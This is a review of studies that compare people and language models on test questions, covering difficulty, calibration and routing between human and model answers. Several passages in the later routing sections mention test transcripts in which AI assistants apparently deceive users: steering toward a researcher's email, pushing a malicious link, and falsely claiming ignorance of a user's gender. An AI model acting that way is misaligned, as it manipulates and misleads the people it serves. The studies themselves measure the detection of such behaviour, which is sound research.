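Recent evidence suggests that people and language models agree only moderately on which questions are hard. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) used 828 questions from Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. It compared how often candidates answered each question correctly with how often 12 set-ups of GPT-5.2 and the Claude 4.5 models did. The rank correlation was 0.40, where 1 would mean that both found the questions hard in the same order.

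The correlation falls short of 1 partly because all 12 set-ups answered the same 81% of the questions correctly, so those questions can't be ranked by how hard they were for the models. García-Hidalgo and colleagues therefore simulated people and models that shared one scale of difficulty, with the models better by a constant amount. The simulated correlation was 0.63, well above the real one. They note that this rules out only the version of a shared scale that they simulated. The 12 set-ups also came from just four models, and the models received the image-based nursing and pharmacy questions without the images, so they weren't answering the same questions as people.

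Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) compared people and chatbots on individual questions in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. In their data, 931 students took a 22-question school chemistry test, and more than 4,800 candidates took the 40-question quantitative part of a university entrance exam. Six chatbots took each test 20 times. Three were older (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and three more recent (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet).

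For each question, the researchers matched people and chatbots on their scores on all the other questions, then tested whether the two groups still differed in their chance of answering correctly. Their preferred method flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 entrance exam questions. Half of the flagged questions favoured the chatbots and half favoured people. In chemistry, the two groups had similar scores overall, but on a question that required reading a diagram of particles in solution, 92% of students and only 48% of the chatbots' attempts were right. On a question about a series of dilutions, 43% of students and 92% of the chatbots' attempts were right.

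Zeinfeld and colleagues tested how often the method raised false alarms by replacing the chatbots with random groups of students, 50 times for each test. The method never flagged a question on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test, three questions gave false alarms in more than 10% of the runs, including one of the ten flagged for chatbots. All three were poor at separating strong students from weak ones, so the researchers recommend leaving such questions out.

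The check uses random groups of many different students, so it does not account for the chatbot group containing only six systems, each repeated 20 times. Any six students, each copied 20 times, would probably show "differences" that were only their own quirks, and a fairer check would use such copies. The matching is also a little circular when nearly half of a test's questions are under suspicion, because the score used to make the groups comparable comes from the same questions.

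Zeinfeld and colleagues acknowledge that DIF could also arise because the tests measure more than one ability. If the chatbots are good at chemistry and bad at reading diagrams, the diagram questions will look biased on a single chemistry scale but might look fair on two scales. DIF on one scale is therefore partly an argument for a multidimensional system such as CAIMIRA. To test whether any differences remain once people and models are matched on all five of CAIMIRA's skills, one could train it separately on the human and AI answers, then compare the relevance and difficulty that each version gives to the same questions. This would be a weak test on the existing data, which include only 20 human test-takers, many of them pooled.

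Some evidence suggests that abilities group differently in people and in models. *CogBattery* (2026) compared how scores on psychological tasks correlate in 54 models and in groups of people. Scores on working-memory tasks correlated at 0.32 in people but only 0.08 in models, and unreliable measurement of the models didn't explain the gap. Working memory may therefore not be a single skill in models. But the broader difference in how tasks grouped together could have been due to chance, and in two further groups of people, only one of six pairs of tasks showed a reliable difference.

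As of November 2026, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) still leaves a common scale for people and language models to future work. The issues it lists to check include differential item functioning (DIF), where people and models of equal ability have different chances of answering an item correctly. They also include whether the test measures comparable things in both groups, and the problem that related models don't give independent evidence.

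### Scales fixed in advance

An evaluator can define the skills before anyone takes the test instead of inferring them from the answers. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, and the ability to model other people's minds. Each scale has a rubric with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, and three example questions per level. They used GPT-4o to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and called the collection ADeLe, for annotated demand levels.

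Five people rated a sample of the questions and then agreed on a level for each. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the scale. These correlations show good agreement about what the rubrics mean, but they don't show that the scales measure real abilities.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. They plot the model's success rate at each level and fit a logistic curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve predicts it would succeed half the time. Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. If they had added thousands of level-5 questions, the model's accuracy would have fallen from 62% to below 40%, but its ability score would have stayed at 4.3 because its success rate at each level would have been the same.

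The number also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, unlike estimates from IRT and factor analysis. That dependence is Zhou and colleagues' main argument against using those methods for AI. Human populations change slowly, so skills estimated from them stay fairly stable, but each new batch of models can shift the estimates or even the factors. Zhou and colleagues also trained simple predictors on the demand levels, and these forecast success on unfamiliar benchmarks better than predictors based on embeddings or fine-tuned models.

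Their profiles also suggest a different view from CAIMIRA's of how skills combine. In one of their illustrations, a system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) faces a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), and they predict that it will fail because its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4. In CAIMIRA, the third ability could have made up for this.

Fixed scales may leave out whatever distinguishes a given person from a given model. For instance, none of the 18 scales measures how indirectly a question is phrased, which is close to the first skill CAIMIRA identified. A rubric also can't guarantee invariance, since two questions at level 4 might be equally hard for people but differ considerably in difficulty for a model.

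Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models and no people. A person could take the same test, but the estimate of 4.3 rests on 3,785 questions, which would take 63 hours at a minute each, for just one of the 18 scales. They also offer a reduced version of the collection. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) ties the levels to the share of the world's population that would answer correctly, so that each step up divides this share by a fixed factor. Its data come from people who took existing tests. These people are rarely typical of the world's population, so a language model helps to adjust the success rates for demographics. If the adjustment is accurate, the result places a model relative to humanity as a whole. Someone choosing an AI partner for a particular radiologist or trivia player would still have to measure that person's skills.

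## What people and models are good at when they answer alone

In 2024, experienced trivia players clearly outperformed most large language models on questions that describe the answer indirectly and avoid naming anything connected with it. The best models matched or beat the players on nearly everything else. Gor and colleagues found this by applying CAIMIRA, their five-skill form of item response theory, to Protobowl players and about 70 AI systems. Several generations of models have come out since, so the players' lead has probably disappeared.

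### Five kinds of question

CAIMIRA's first skill, *abductive recall*, covers questions with indirect clues, many of which tell a story or portray a character. One question describes a painting in which a girl steps on a dog, a nun stands next to a servant, and a figure pauses on the stairs at the back (*Las Meninas*). These questions can be on any subject. In the paper's opening illustration, a question about the shapes in a theorem of Pascal's (hexagons) counts as three-quarters abductive recall and one-quarter science. People did best relative to AI on these questions. Search programs did badly because the questions have little in common with the Wikipedia pages that answer them.

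In questions about *history and events*, it is clearer what is missing, but the answerer has to connect several facts. For example, one task is to name the man killed by a crossbow bolt while besieging a castle called Charlus-Chabrol (Richard I of England). The larger language models often beat both people and search programs on these questions.

*Scientific facts* covers knowledge of a particular field, such as which organelle has DNA that comes only from the mother (mitochondria). People and large models both did well. Search programs did as well when they could return enough documents. GRIT, which searches by meaning, found the answer in the first document it returned for 84.1% of the questions in one science group, and in the first ten for 99.5%.

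*Cultural records* questions are about who did what, such as which scientist described splitting white light with a prism in a book called *Opticks* (Newton). They were easy for almost all people and systems, including search programs, because they closely resemble the relevant Wikipedia pages.

The fifth skill, *complex semantics*, concerns well-known subjects described in intricate sentences with unusual words. One question asks for the character who wears a washbasin as a helmet and attacks a stash of wineskins (Don Quixote). The unusual words help keyword search. BM25, a standard keyword search program, had the answer in its first ten documents for 96.0% of the group of questions that depends most on this skill, compared with 85.2% for GRIT and 82.5% for individual players. Small language models with no search tool did poorly.

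The last two skills matter to fewer of the Protobowl questions than the first three, so the estimates for them have less behind them.

### Scores by group of questions

To see where each kind of test-taker failed, Gor and colleagues multiplied each question's relevance to a skill by its difficulty on that skill. This gave every question a profile of five numbers, and a clustering program sorted the questions into twelve groups with similar profiles. These are the percentages of correct answers:

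| Group of questions | One player | 15 players | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | GRIT, ten documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abduction (very hard) | 76.2 | 85.2 | 49.5 | 76.2 | 55.9 |
| Mixed bag (hard) | 74.9 | 84.2 | 90.9 | 96.7 | 85.8 |
| Mixed abduction (hard) | 80.2 | 87.1 | 89.1 | 96.6 | 90.2 |
| Scientific reasoning (medium) | 87.1 | 92.4 | 88.6 | 94.1 | 95.0 |
| Geopolitics 2 (medium) | 85.0 | 89.0 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 83.1 |
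| Science 1 (easy) | 88.7 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 99.3 | 99.5 |
| Historical reasoning (easy) | 91.6 | 96.0 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 89.3 |
| Mixed semantics (easy) | 82.5 | 87.7 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 85.2 |
| History 1 (very easy) | 94.2 | 96.5 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 95.5 |
| Science history (very easy) | 92.4 | 95.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Cultural history (very easy) | 96.6 | 96.0 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| Mixed culture (very easy) | 89.6 | 95.9 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
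| All questions | 84.2 | 90.6 | 90.9 | 96.2 | 88.6 |

The group names are only loosely descriptive. The "Scientific reasoning" group includes questions about the novelist Lois Lowry and a pop song's music video, and it depends more on abductive recall than on science. GRIT's scores are generous because it only had to find the answer, not state it.

The paper's analysis states that people surpass GPT-4 Turbo at abductive recall, which seems to conflict with its conclusion that GPT-4 Turbo matches individual players. On the hardest group of questions, players did lead GPT-4 Turbo, by 76.2% to 49.5%. GPT-4o matched the players' score exactly, so "GPT-4 Turbo" in the conclusion may be a mistake for "GPT-4o". The conclusion could also refer to easier questions. On "scientific reasoning", the group with the second-largest share of abductive recall, GPT-4 Turbo and individual players were nearly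 level (88.6% and 87.1%).

Gor and colleagues also describe GPT-4 Turbo as struggling on the "mixed bag" group and falling markedly behind people, but their figures put it 16 points ahead of individual players. Individual players therefore led GPT-4 Turbo on only one of the twelve groups, and that lead may have come partly from being able to wait before buzzing. When 15 players were pooled, people also led on "scientific reasoning", by about 4 points.

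People have even less of an advantage over GPT-4o. It beat individual players on eleven of the twelve question groups and tied them on the other. Pooled groups of 15 players beat it only on the hardest questions, by 9 points.

### What newer models have changed

Indirect clues no longer seem to give people an advantage over models. The question writers for Gor and colleagues' later tournaments relied on such clues to make the questions hard for models, but the AI agents still won by a wide margin on far more questions than experienced human teams did.

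Everyday reasoning in text has gone the same way. SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about physical situations, social situations and verbal tricks, which need no more than a high-school education. Nine people averaged 83.7%. The project's website used to say that this beat every model, including Anthropic's Claude Fable at 81.9%, but the team has crossed that claim out. (With nine people, a gap of two points was never strong evidence anyway.)

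People did keep a large lead in a recent test of finding civic information. *CIVI* (2026) compared people with AI search agents on the same 150 questions:

| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| People | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.3% |

The difference between two solo scores equals the opportunity minus the risk. For people and Gemini 3.1 Pro the difference is 15.3 points, so people must have been right and the model wrong on at least 15.3% of the questions. The risk can't exceed 7.3%, the share that people got wrong. These questions therefore offer a pair much better prospects than trivia does, but all four models are older than the leading models of December 2026, so the test is worth repeating.

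### Easy questions, every time

AI has contributed to computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, but leading models still miscount coffee mugs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often these models fail at tasks most people find simple. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

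They began by writing new questions, each testing a single basic ability. They kept a question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that it was easy to explain, that people could solve it without expertise, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. They then turned each question into a family of four close variants. The exam has 136 families, or 544 questions, covering 20 abilities. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 questions have images and 228 have only text, and that 432 of the 544 are private so that models can't train on them.

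Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five scored as follows:

| What counts as success | Score of the best five |
|---|---|
| One answer to one question | 96% to 98% |
| Solving the family within four tries | 100% |
| Solving all four variants consistently across repeated tries | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies the model at 92.4% as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the second and third measures differed by 7.6 to 80.1 points.

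Part of that gap comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. A model or person who is right 97% of the time, with unrelated errors, will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that a majority of people can complete, which is a lower bar than 97%, so the exam's design doesn't by itself show that people outperform the best models. To show that, people would have to answer whole families repeatedly under the same rule.

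Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. Rojas reports that misjudging position, direction or a path made up 31% and miscounting objects 23%. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text, because a model that has misread the picture will reason from the wrong facts.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) supports this. It tests things that people tend to grasp at a glance, such as which way someone is facing, what probably happened just before a picture, or how many objects an obstacle hides. Missing or misreading something visible caused 53% of the models' failures, failing to infer something unseen caused 41%, and faulty logic caused only 5%. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses in models, using 2,876 visual questions selected to be easy for people, on tasks such as counting and tracking. These results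 are consistent with those from the school chemistry question about a diagram of particles, on which students did far better than chatbots.

All these visual sets were built in ways that favour people, so they can't be used to measure how often a model misreads a typical chart or photograph. But they make images the best place to look for questions that a person can answer and a leading model can't.

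### Knowing when one knows

Someone who knows less than a model can still be a useful partner if they can tell when they are right. Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, is usually measured over a whole set of answers, which can hide large errors in confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 Quizbowl questions twice, after the first clue and after the last, and always reports 60% confidence. It is right 20 times after the first clue and 100 times after the last. Its overall accuracy is 120 out of 200, or 60%, so it looks perfectly calibrated. But its confidence is 40 points too high when the clues are hard and 40 points too low when they are easy, and in a match it would keep buzzing too early.

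*GRACE*, a set of questions that Sung and colleagues commissioned, exposes errors of this kind by giving clues one at a time. Live matches between human and model teams produced 1,749 records of when each team answered, how confident it was, and whether it was right. People were less accurate than the models but generally better calibrated. Sung and colleagues propose a measure, CalScore, to identify the kinds of model miscalibration that differ from people's.

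The result is biased against models, because the writers had to write each question so that GPT-3.5 would answer wrongly until late in it. Such a set will contain many clues that lead similar models into confident mistakes. People might look no better calibrated on clues written to mislead them. The models in those matches are also much weaker than those of late 2026, so the comparison needs repeating.

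Models look even worse calibrated on very hard questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors introduced Humanity's Last Exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), and most of the models they tested had calibration errors above 70%. For example, a model that claims 85% confidence and gets 10% right is off by 75 points. The exam's creators had kept questions that models of the time failed, which raises the error. Without people's confidence on the same questions, we can't tell whether people or models were better calibrated.

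Asking a model the same question several times is a rough substitute for its stated confidence. If the answers vary, at least one is wrong. This should catch many of the slips in *Humanity's First Exam*, where the best models could solve every family of questions within four tries. Repeated asking can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

### The balance in late 2026

| Ability | Who is ahead | Basis |
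|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts from direct clues | Models | GPT-4o beat individual players on eleven of twelve groups of questions in 2024 |
| Identifying something from indirect clues | Probably models | GPT-4o tied with individual players, and later agents beat teams on new questions |
| Everyday reasoning in text | Level, or models | Claude Fable came within two points of nine people, and SimpleBench has dropped its claim that people lead |
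| Finding civic information | People, against Gemini 3.1 Pro | *CIVI*, on 150 shared questions |
| Counting, locating and tracking things in images | Probably people | Most remaining errors in *Humanity's First Exam* are visual |
| Knowing when an answer is likely to be wrong | People, against older models | *GRACE* |

The first row is the most reliable. The fifth rests mostly on tests of models alone, and the last is the most likely to have changed without anyone measuring it. The people tested also differ from row to row. Quizbowl players know far more trivia than most people, so a typical person would be further behind the models in the first two rows.

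### Could a second model replace the person?

A person is worth adding for the questions that they get right and the model gets wrong. A second model might cover the same questions at lower cost. In the earlier example, a model missed 30 of 100 questions and the person got 10 of those right. Suppose a second model gets 12 of the 30 right, including 7 of the person's 10. If we can tell which model to believe, the person now adds only 3 correct answers. If the second model misses all 30, it adds nothing and the person still adds 10.

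So it matters how often models fail on the same questions. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 medical questions. All twelve were right on 47.1% and all twelve were wrong on 3.5%. If each model had been right 80% of the time and their errors had been unrelated, all twelve would have been right on about 7% of the questions, and we would expect no question that all twelve got wrong. The models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, partly because some questions are harder for everyone, including people.

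Faulty answer keys may explain another part of the shared errors. When Claude Opus 5.5 checked the 107 questions that every model missed, it judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of them. That would leave 42 shared errors, or 1.4% of all the questions. However, a model that makes the same mistakes as the others would also reject a correct key, so doctors would need to check the keys.

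The four leading models in that study disagreed on 445 questions, or 14.5% of the total. Choosing among their answers makes no difference when all four agree, so even perfect choices could improve on any one model's accuracy by at most 14.5 percentage points. The actual gain would be smaller because each model already answers some of the disputed questions correctly.

Leading models differ more on long coding tasks. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which used about 100 tasks in unfamiliar code, the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra correlated at only 0.42. They differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Claude ahead on 8 and GPT-6 Astra on 6. Each task score averaged only a few runs, and random variation between runs would lower the correlation, so the two models may be somewhat more alike than this suggests. Still, a programmer who uses one of them might gain a good deal from trying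 the other before asking a colleague. A colleague could help more on the 20 tasks where both models scored below 60%.

Adding a second model looks least promising for image tasks. On the *Humanity's Sixth Sense* tasks that five or more models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models failed for the same cause. Some of this agreement would arise by chance, since the two most common causes account for 21% and 20% of all failures, but not as much as 80%. If one model misses the decisive detail in a picture, a second will often miss it too, and a person is more likely to notice it.

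## Combining answers that were given separately

The simplest way to combine a person's answers with a model's is to have each answer separately and let a program merge the results. For each question, the program can either choose one of the two answers, which is called routing, or pool them in a kind of vote. Because the person and the model don't interact, neither can lead the other to abandon a correct answer.

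### A person or a second machine

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues worked out when pairing a machine with a person helps more than pairing it with another machine. They asked 145 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, oven and truck, and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks sorted the same 4,800 pictures. None of the networks was a language model, but the mathematics applies to any two sources of answers.

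It assumes that each partner gives every category a score, and that the correct category usually scores higher. A partner's strength is the size of this advantage compared with the random noise in the scores. We can write *h* for the person's strength, *m* for the machine's, and ρ for the correlation between their noise, which is high if a picture that misleads one usually misleads the other. If a program combines the scores in the best possible way, the pair's strength *S* is given by

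S² = (h² + m² − 2ρhm) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

Steyvers and colleagues used correlations close to those in their data, which were 0.33 for a person and a machine, 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two machines. If we set the person's strength to 1, the formula gives these values:

| Pair | Machine as strong as the person | Machine 1.5 times as strong |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Two machines | 1.08 | 1.62 |
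| Person and machine | 1.23 | 1.59 |

When the partners are equally strong, the mixed pair is the best of the three because its members' errors overlap least. Once the machine is about 1.4 times as strong as the person, a second machine becomes the better addition. Even if the person's and the machine's errors were unrelated, a second machine would become better at about 2.4 times. In the right-hand column, where one machine alone has a strength of 1.5, adding the person still helps a little, but only if the program is given the right weight for each partner.

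On the most distorted pictures, combining a person's answer with a machine's, without confidence ratings, gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding the person's confidence rating raised this to 68.6%, and adding the machine's as well raised it to 72.2%.

### What a router can gain

Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and a router sends people the 100 questions the model is least confident about. The model would have got 45 of those right, and people get 50. Together they get 705 right, half a percentage point more than the model alone.

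That small gain might be the net result of people correcting 20 of the model's errors and introducing 15 new ones. The gain equals the share of questions sent to people multiplied by their advantage over the model on those questions, here 10% × 5 points. A large gain therefore requires sending many questions to people or finding questions on which they do much better than the model.

In this example, the router found questions on which the model did unusually badly because the model's confidence had good *discrimination*, meaning that it was higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Calibration alone wouldn't have been enough. If a calibrated model had reported 70% confidence on every question, the router could only have picked 100 at random, and the model would have got about 70 of them right. If people still got 50 right, the system would have lost 2 points.

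A badly calibrated model can be easier to route. For example, a model might report 85% confidence on the 100 hard questions and 95% on the rest. Both figures are far too high, but a threshold of 90% picks out exactly the right questions. Calibration matters more when the router compares the model's confidence with the person's, because the router will choose an overconfident partner too often.

A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for confidence assigned at random. Rescaling confidence to match accuracy improves calibration but barely changes AUROC, because it mostly keeps the answers in the same order.

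Even perfect discrimination between the model's right and wrong answers doesn't guarantee a gain from routing, because people may get the same questions wrong.

### A strong model and lay raters

Xu and colleagues tested routing on 1,886 questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and possible deception by AI assistants. Over 420 lay raters answered them between November 2025 and February 2026, with at least three raters per question. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times. The researchers took its most common answer as final and averaged the confidence it stated when giving that answer. They used 40% of the questions to rescale confidence and choose thresholds, then tested both on the rest.

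They tried four rules:

| Rule | When the router uses people's answer |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The model's confidence is below a set level |
| Two thresholds | The model's confidence is below one level and people's is above another |
| Compare | The model's confidence is no higher than people's |
| Threshold and compare | The model's confidence is below a set level and no higher than people's |

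The compare rule needs people's answer to every question. The other three save human effort because they need that answer only when the model's confidence is below the set level.

On the 952 test questions outside the nearly solved set, the model scored 68.9% and people scored 49.9% by majority vote. The best routers scored 69.3%, a gain of four questions over the model. With the two-threshold rule, three of those were in FACTS Search and one was in the graduate-level science set. Always choosing the right answer when either had it would have gained 8.9 points, because people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions.

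A gain of four questions could easily be luck. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting a true effect of this size. A standard significance test gives a false positive about 5% of the time when there is no effect, so the experiment could hardly distinguish a benefit this small from no benefit.

The results on their low-confidence questions show why routing could help so little. They selected the 10% of questions in each set on which the model was least confident (20% for one set), for a total of 122 test questions. The model got 46 of these right and the human majority got 43. Sending all of them to people would have made the system slightly less accurate, even though the model was far less accurate on these questions than usual.

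Discrimination also depended on the task. The best confidence measure reached an AUROC of 0.81 on a sample of 191 questions from all the sets. Some of that score probably came from telling hard sets from easy ones, which doesn't help if people find the same sets hard. The model was often wrong about 306 transcripts in which an AI assistant might have been deceiving someone. On these, all 39 measures tested scored about 0.5, which is no better than chance at identifying the model's errors.

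Xu and colleagues then read the questions on which people and the model disagreed. In FACTS Search, all 12 questions that only people got right needed a single lookup, such as finding an actor's oldest film as a producer. The questions that only the model got right required chaining facts together. In the transcripts, people noticed social manipulation, such as an assistant steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address. The model was better at detecting suspicious links and wrong amounts in routine transactions.

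Shi and colleagues tested these patterns as routing rules by writing them into instructions for GPT-5.4-mini, which read each new question and decided whether a person or the model should answer it. Across eight new question sets, the system scored on average about 1 point below the model alone, a difference that could be due to chance, and 15 points below perfect routing. The instructions were also hard to apply consistently. When the researchers added worked examples, 20 of 54 logic puzzles switched from one partner to the other. GPT-5.4-mini described the same puzzles as mechanical work when it sent them to people and as formal reasoning when it sent them to the model.

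### Equal partners

The 19-point gap between the partners could explain Xu and colleagues' result. The gap was much smaller in Shi and colleagues' study, where groups of three raters scored 62.5% by vote and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.3%. The 416 raters, also recruited online, gave 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions in July and August 2026. The questions covered factual and cultural knowledge, reasoning, bias, people's preferences between AI replies, deception, and unsafe actions by AI agents.

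People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so choosing the right answer whenever either gave it would have scored 78.0%. People were also more useful partners than a second model. On the test questions, choosing perfectly between Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash would have scored 74.9%, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% for choosing perfectly between either model and people. This fits what Steyvers and colleagues predicted for equally strong partners, although a group of three raters costs far more than another model.

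The routers captured very little of this. Shi and colleagues evaluated 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure, rescaling method and pair of partners. For each, they took whichever routing rule did best on the test questions, which favours the routers. The routers still averaged 0.3 points below the better partner.

That comparison is demanding in one respect, because the better partner changes from set to set and nobody knows in advance which it will be. Over all the test questions, the best router for Sonnet and unassisted people scored 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. The gain is statistically reliable, but choosing perfectly between them would have gained 12 points. The routers did best on the factual search questions, where Sonnet scored 81.2% and people 80.4%. The best router scored 86.2% on these questions, achieving about half of the available gain.

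Some routers hardly combined the two partners' answers. One rule used a formula fitted to both partners' confidence. When the model was Gemini, this rule chose the model's answer every time, so it missed all 418 questions on which people could have corrected the model. Other failures occurred because the model made the same mistake consistently. On a task that asked whether a household robot should refuse a dangerous instruction, one router measured confidence by the agreement among Sonnet's five answers to each question. It missed 39 corrections by people because all five answers to those questions were wrong in the same way.

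Access to a model's internal workings didn't reliably help either. Shi and colleagues trained several predictors to estimate when Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model whose internal activity researchers can inspect, answered correctly. The predictors helped on some question sets, but none consistently beat the better partner.

Some signals may be better than confidence for deciding whose answer to use. The cultural questions each ask for four true-or-false judgements. In disagreements where Sonnet had marked more than one statement true, people were right 96 times and Sonnet was right 23 times. Where it had marked exactly one true, Sonnet was right 133 times and people were right 20 times. Using people's answers whenever Sonnet marked several statements true would have added 73 correct answers, or about 6 percentage points. But this pattern probably arises because 93% of these questions have exactly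 one true statement. Telling Sonnet this might have fixed many of the same errors without human help.

### Showing people some of the model's work

If raters can't correct enough errors by themselves, a program can help them without a conversation. It can show a rater some of the model's work, collect the rater's answer, and then route as before.

Xu and colleagues tried *top-2 assistance*, which shows the rater the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On the 122 low-confidence questions, it raised the average rater's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and 5.3 points on those it had got wrong. Only the larger gain was statistically significant, and Xu and colleagues conclude that raters relied too much on the suggestions. This evidence is fairly weak because the difference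 between the two gains (12 points) has a margin of error of about 14 points.

Shi and colleagues found a more worrying pattern when they showed people three candidate answers, a method they called top-N assistance. They put the answers in random order and hid the model's confidence so that people wouldn't just pick its top answer. Overall accuracy barely changed, falling from 62.5% to 61.7%. But people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet got wrong, while it rose by 7.3 points on those Sonnet got right.

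The assisted raters were therefore much less useful to a router. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the questions, so the share of all questions on which raters could correct it fell from 12.7% (0.367 × 34.7) without assistance to 7.1% (0.206 × 34.7) with it. A router that always chose correctly between Sonnet and the assisted raters would have scored about 72%, almost 6 points less than with unassisted raters.

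This is partly because people rarely picked the correct candidate from the list when the model favoured a wrong one. In such cases, Shi and colleagues found that only 11% of raters who chose from the list picked the correct candidate in one deception task, and 16% did so when judging which of two replies a user had preferred. The raters couldn't see which candidate the model favoured, so the accompanying explanations may have persuaded them.

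In one transcript, an AI assistant gave an answer about eating disorders that assumed the user was male. When the user asked about this, it replied that it had no information about their gender. All three unassisted raters correctly called the reply deceptive. The assisted raters saw an argument that the reply was truthful, along with the correct objection that the earlier answer had implied a gender. Two of the three assisted raters chose the wrong verdict.

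Some of the fall occurred because the program that generated candidates for the search questions couldn't search the web, although the version of Sonnet used for comparison could. Top-N assistance lowered people's accuracy on those questions by 26.3 points, which suggests the candidates were often bad. The researchers also ran the assisted and unassisted conditions as separate studies without confirmed random assignment, so the groups of raters may have differed.

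When the model was wrong, people's accuracy rose slightly in Xu and colleagues' study and fell sharply in Shi and colleagues' study. The choice of questions may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues showed candidates only on questions where the model was unsure, and unassisted raters were right on just 19.3% of those it got wrong, so bad advice could not lower accuracy by much. Shi and colleagues showed candidates on every question, including many on which the model was confidently wrong and people had been right.

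### Dividing a question into parts

With *subtask delegation*, people help with only part of a question. In Xu and colleagues' version, GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks, about nine on average, and gave each one an answer and a confidence score. Raters had to answer the subtasks below 80% confidence, a fifth of the total, and could change the model's answers to the rest. The model then combined the answers into a final response.

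The method worked when the parts were separate lookups. On 20 difficult search questions, it scored 55%, compared with 45% for unassisted people and 30% for the model. On long reading passages, it scored 62.5%, compared with 37.5% for people. But the model alone also scored 62.5%, and the method had passed almost no subtasks to people, so they probably contributed very little.

The method failed badly on questions that required holding several constraints in mind. On 12 graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 8.3%. On the 17 transcripts of possible deception, every answer was wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split the task into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and cats, none of them about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Guessing would have got about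 half right, so the combined answers may not have addressed the question at all.

In their own version, Shi and colleagues had the model, this time Gemini 3 Flash, state the overall goal and explain why each subtask mattered to that goal. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, much as it had with candidate answers. On the cultural questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters were mostly reviewing its work.

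Subtasks can also mislead people even when the model's final answer is right. For one question, raters had to name a Danish film director born 24 years after a certain singer and 60 years after a certain producer. Gemini's final answer was correct, but raters saw only its partial answers. Three raters each started from a different suggestion, including a producer born in 1863 and another person born in 1909, and each arrived at a different wrong director.

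### Evidence without a verdict

Fact-checking has produced better results. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) combined human and AI ratings of whether AI-written statements were true, using the AI's confidence to choose between them. Xu and colleagues report scores of 87.7% for the AI, 80.6% for people and 89.3% for the combination. The gain of 1.6 points over the AI is equivalent to correcting about one in eight of its errors.

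Jain and colleagues also gave raters different kinds of help. When raters saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. When they saw only the search results and evidence the AI had found, they were better at judging when to trust it.

A likely reason is that a rater can agree with a verdict without checking anything, but has to read the evidence to reach their own. Evidence also gives the rater new information without adding another opinion. It can still mislead if the AI's search missed the important source. This approach is better suited to questions that a document can settle than to judgements about humour or manners.

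### Pooling many answers

A router discards one partner's answer each time, whereas pooling can use both. The difference is small when one person and one model choose between two options, because when they disagree the program has to pick one of their answers. If it gives each partner a fixed weight and ignores confidence, it always picks the answer from the partner with the larger weight, so the pair scores exactly what that partner would have scored alone.

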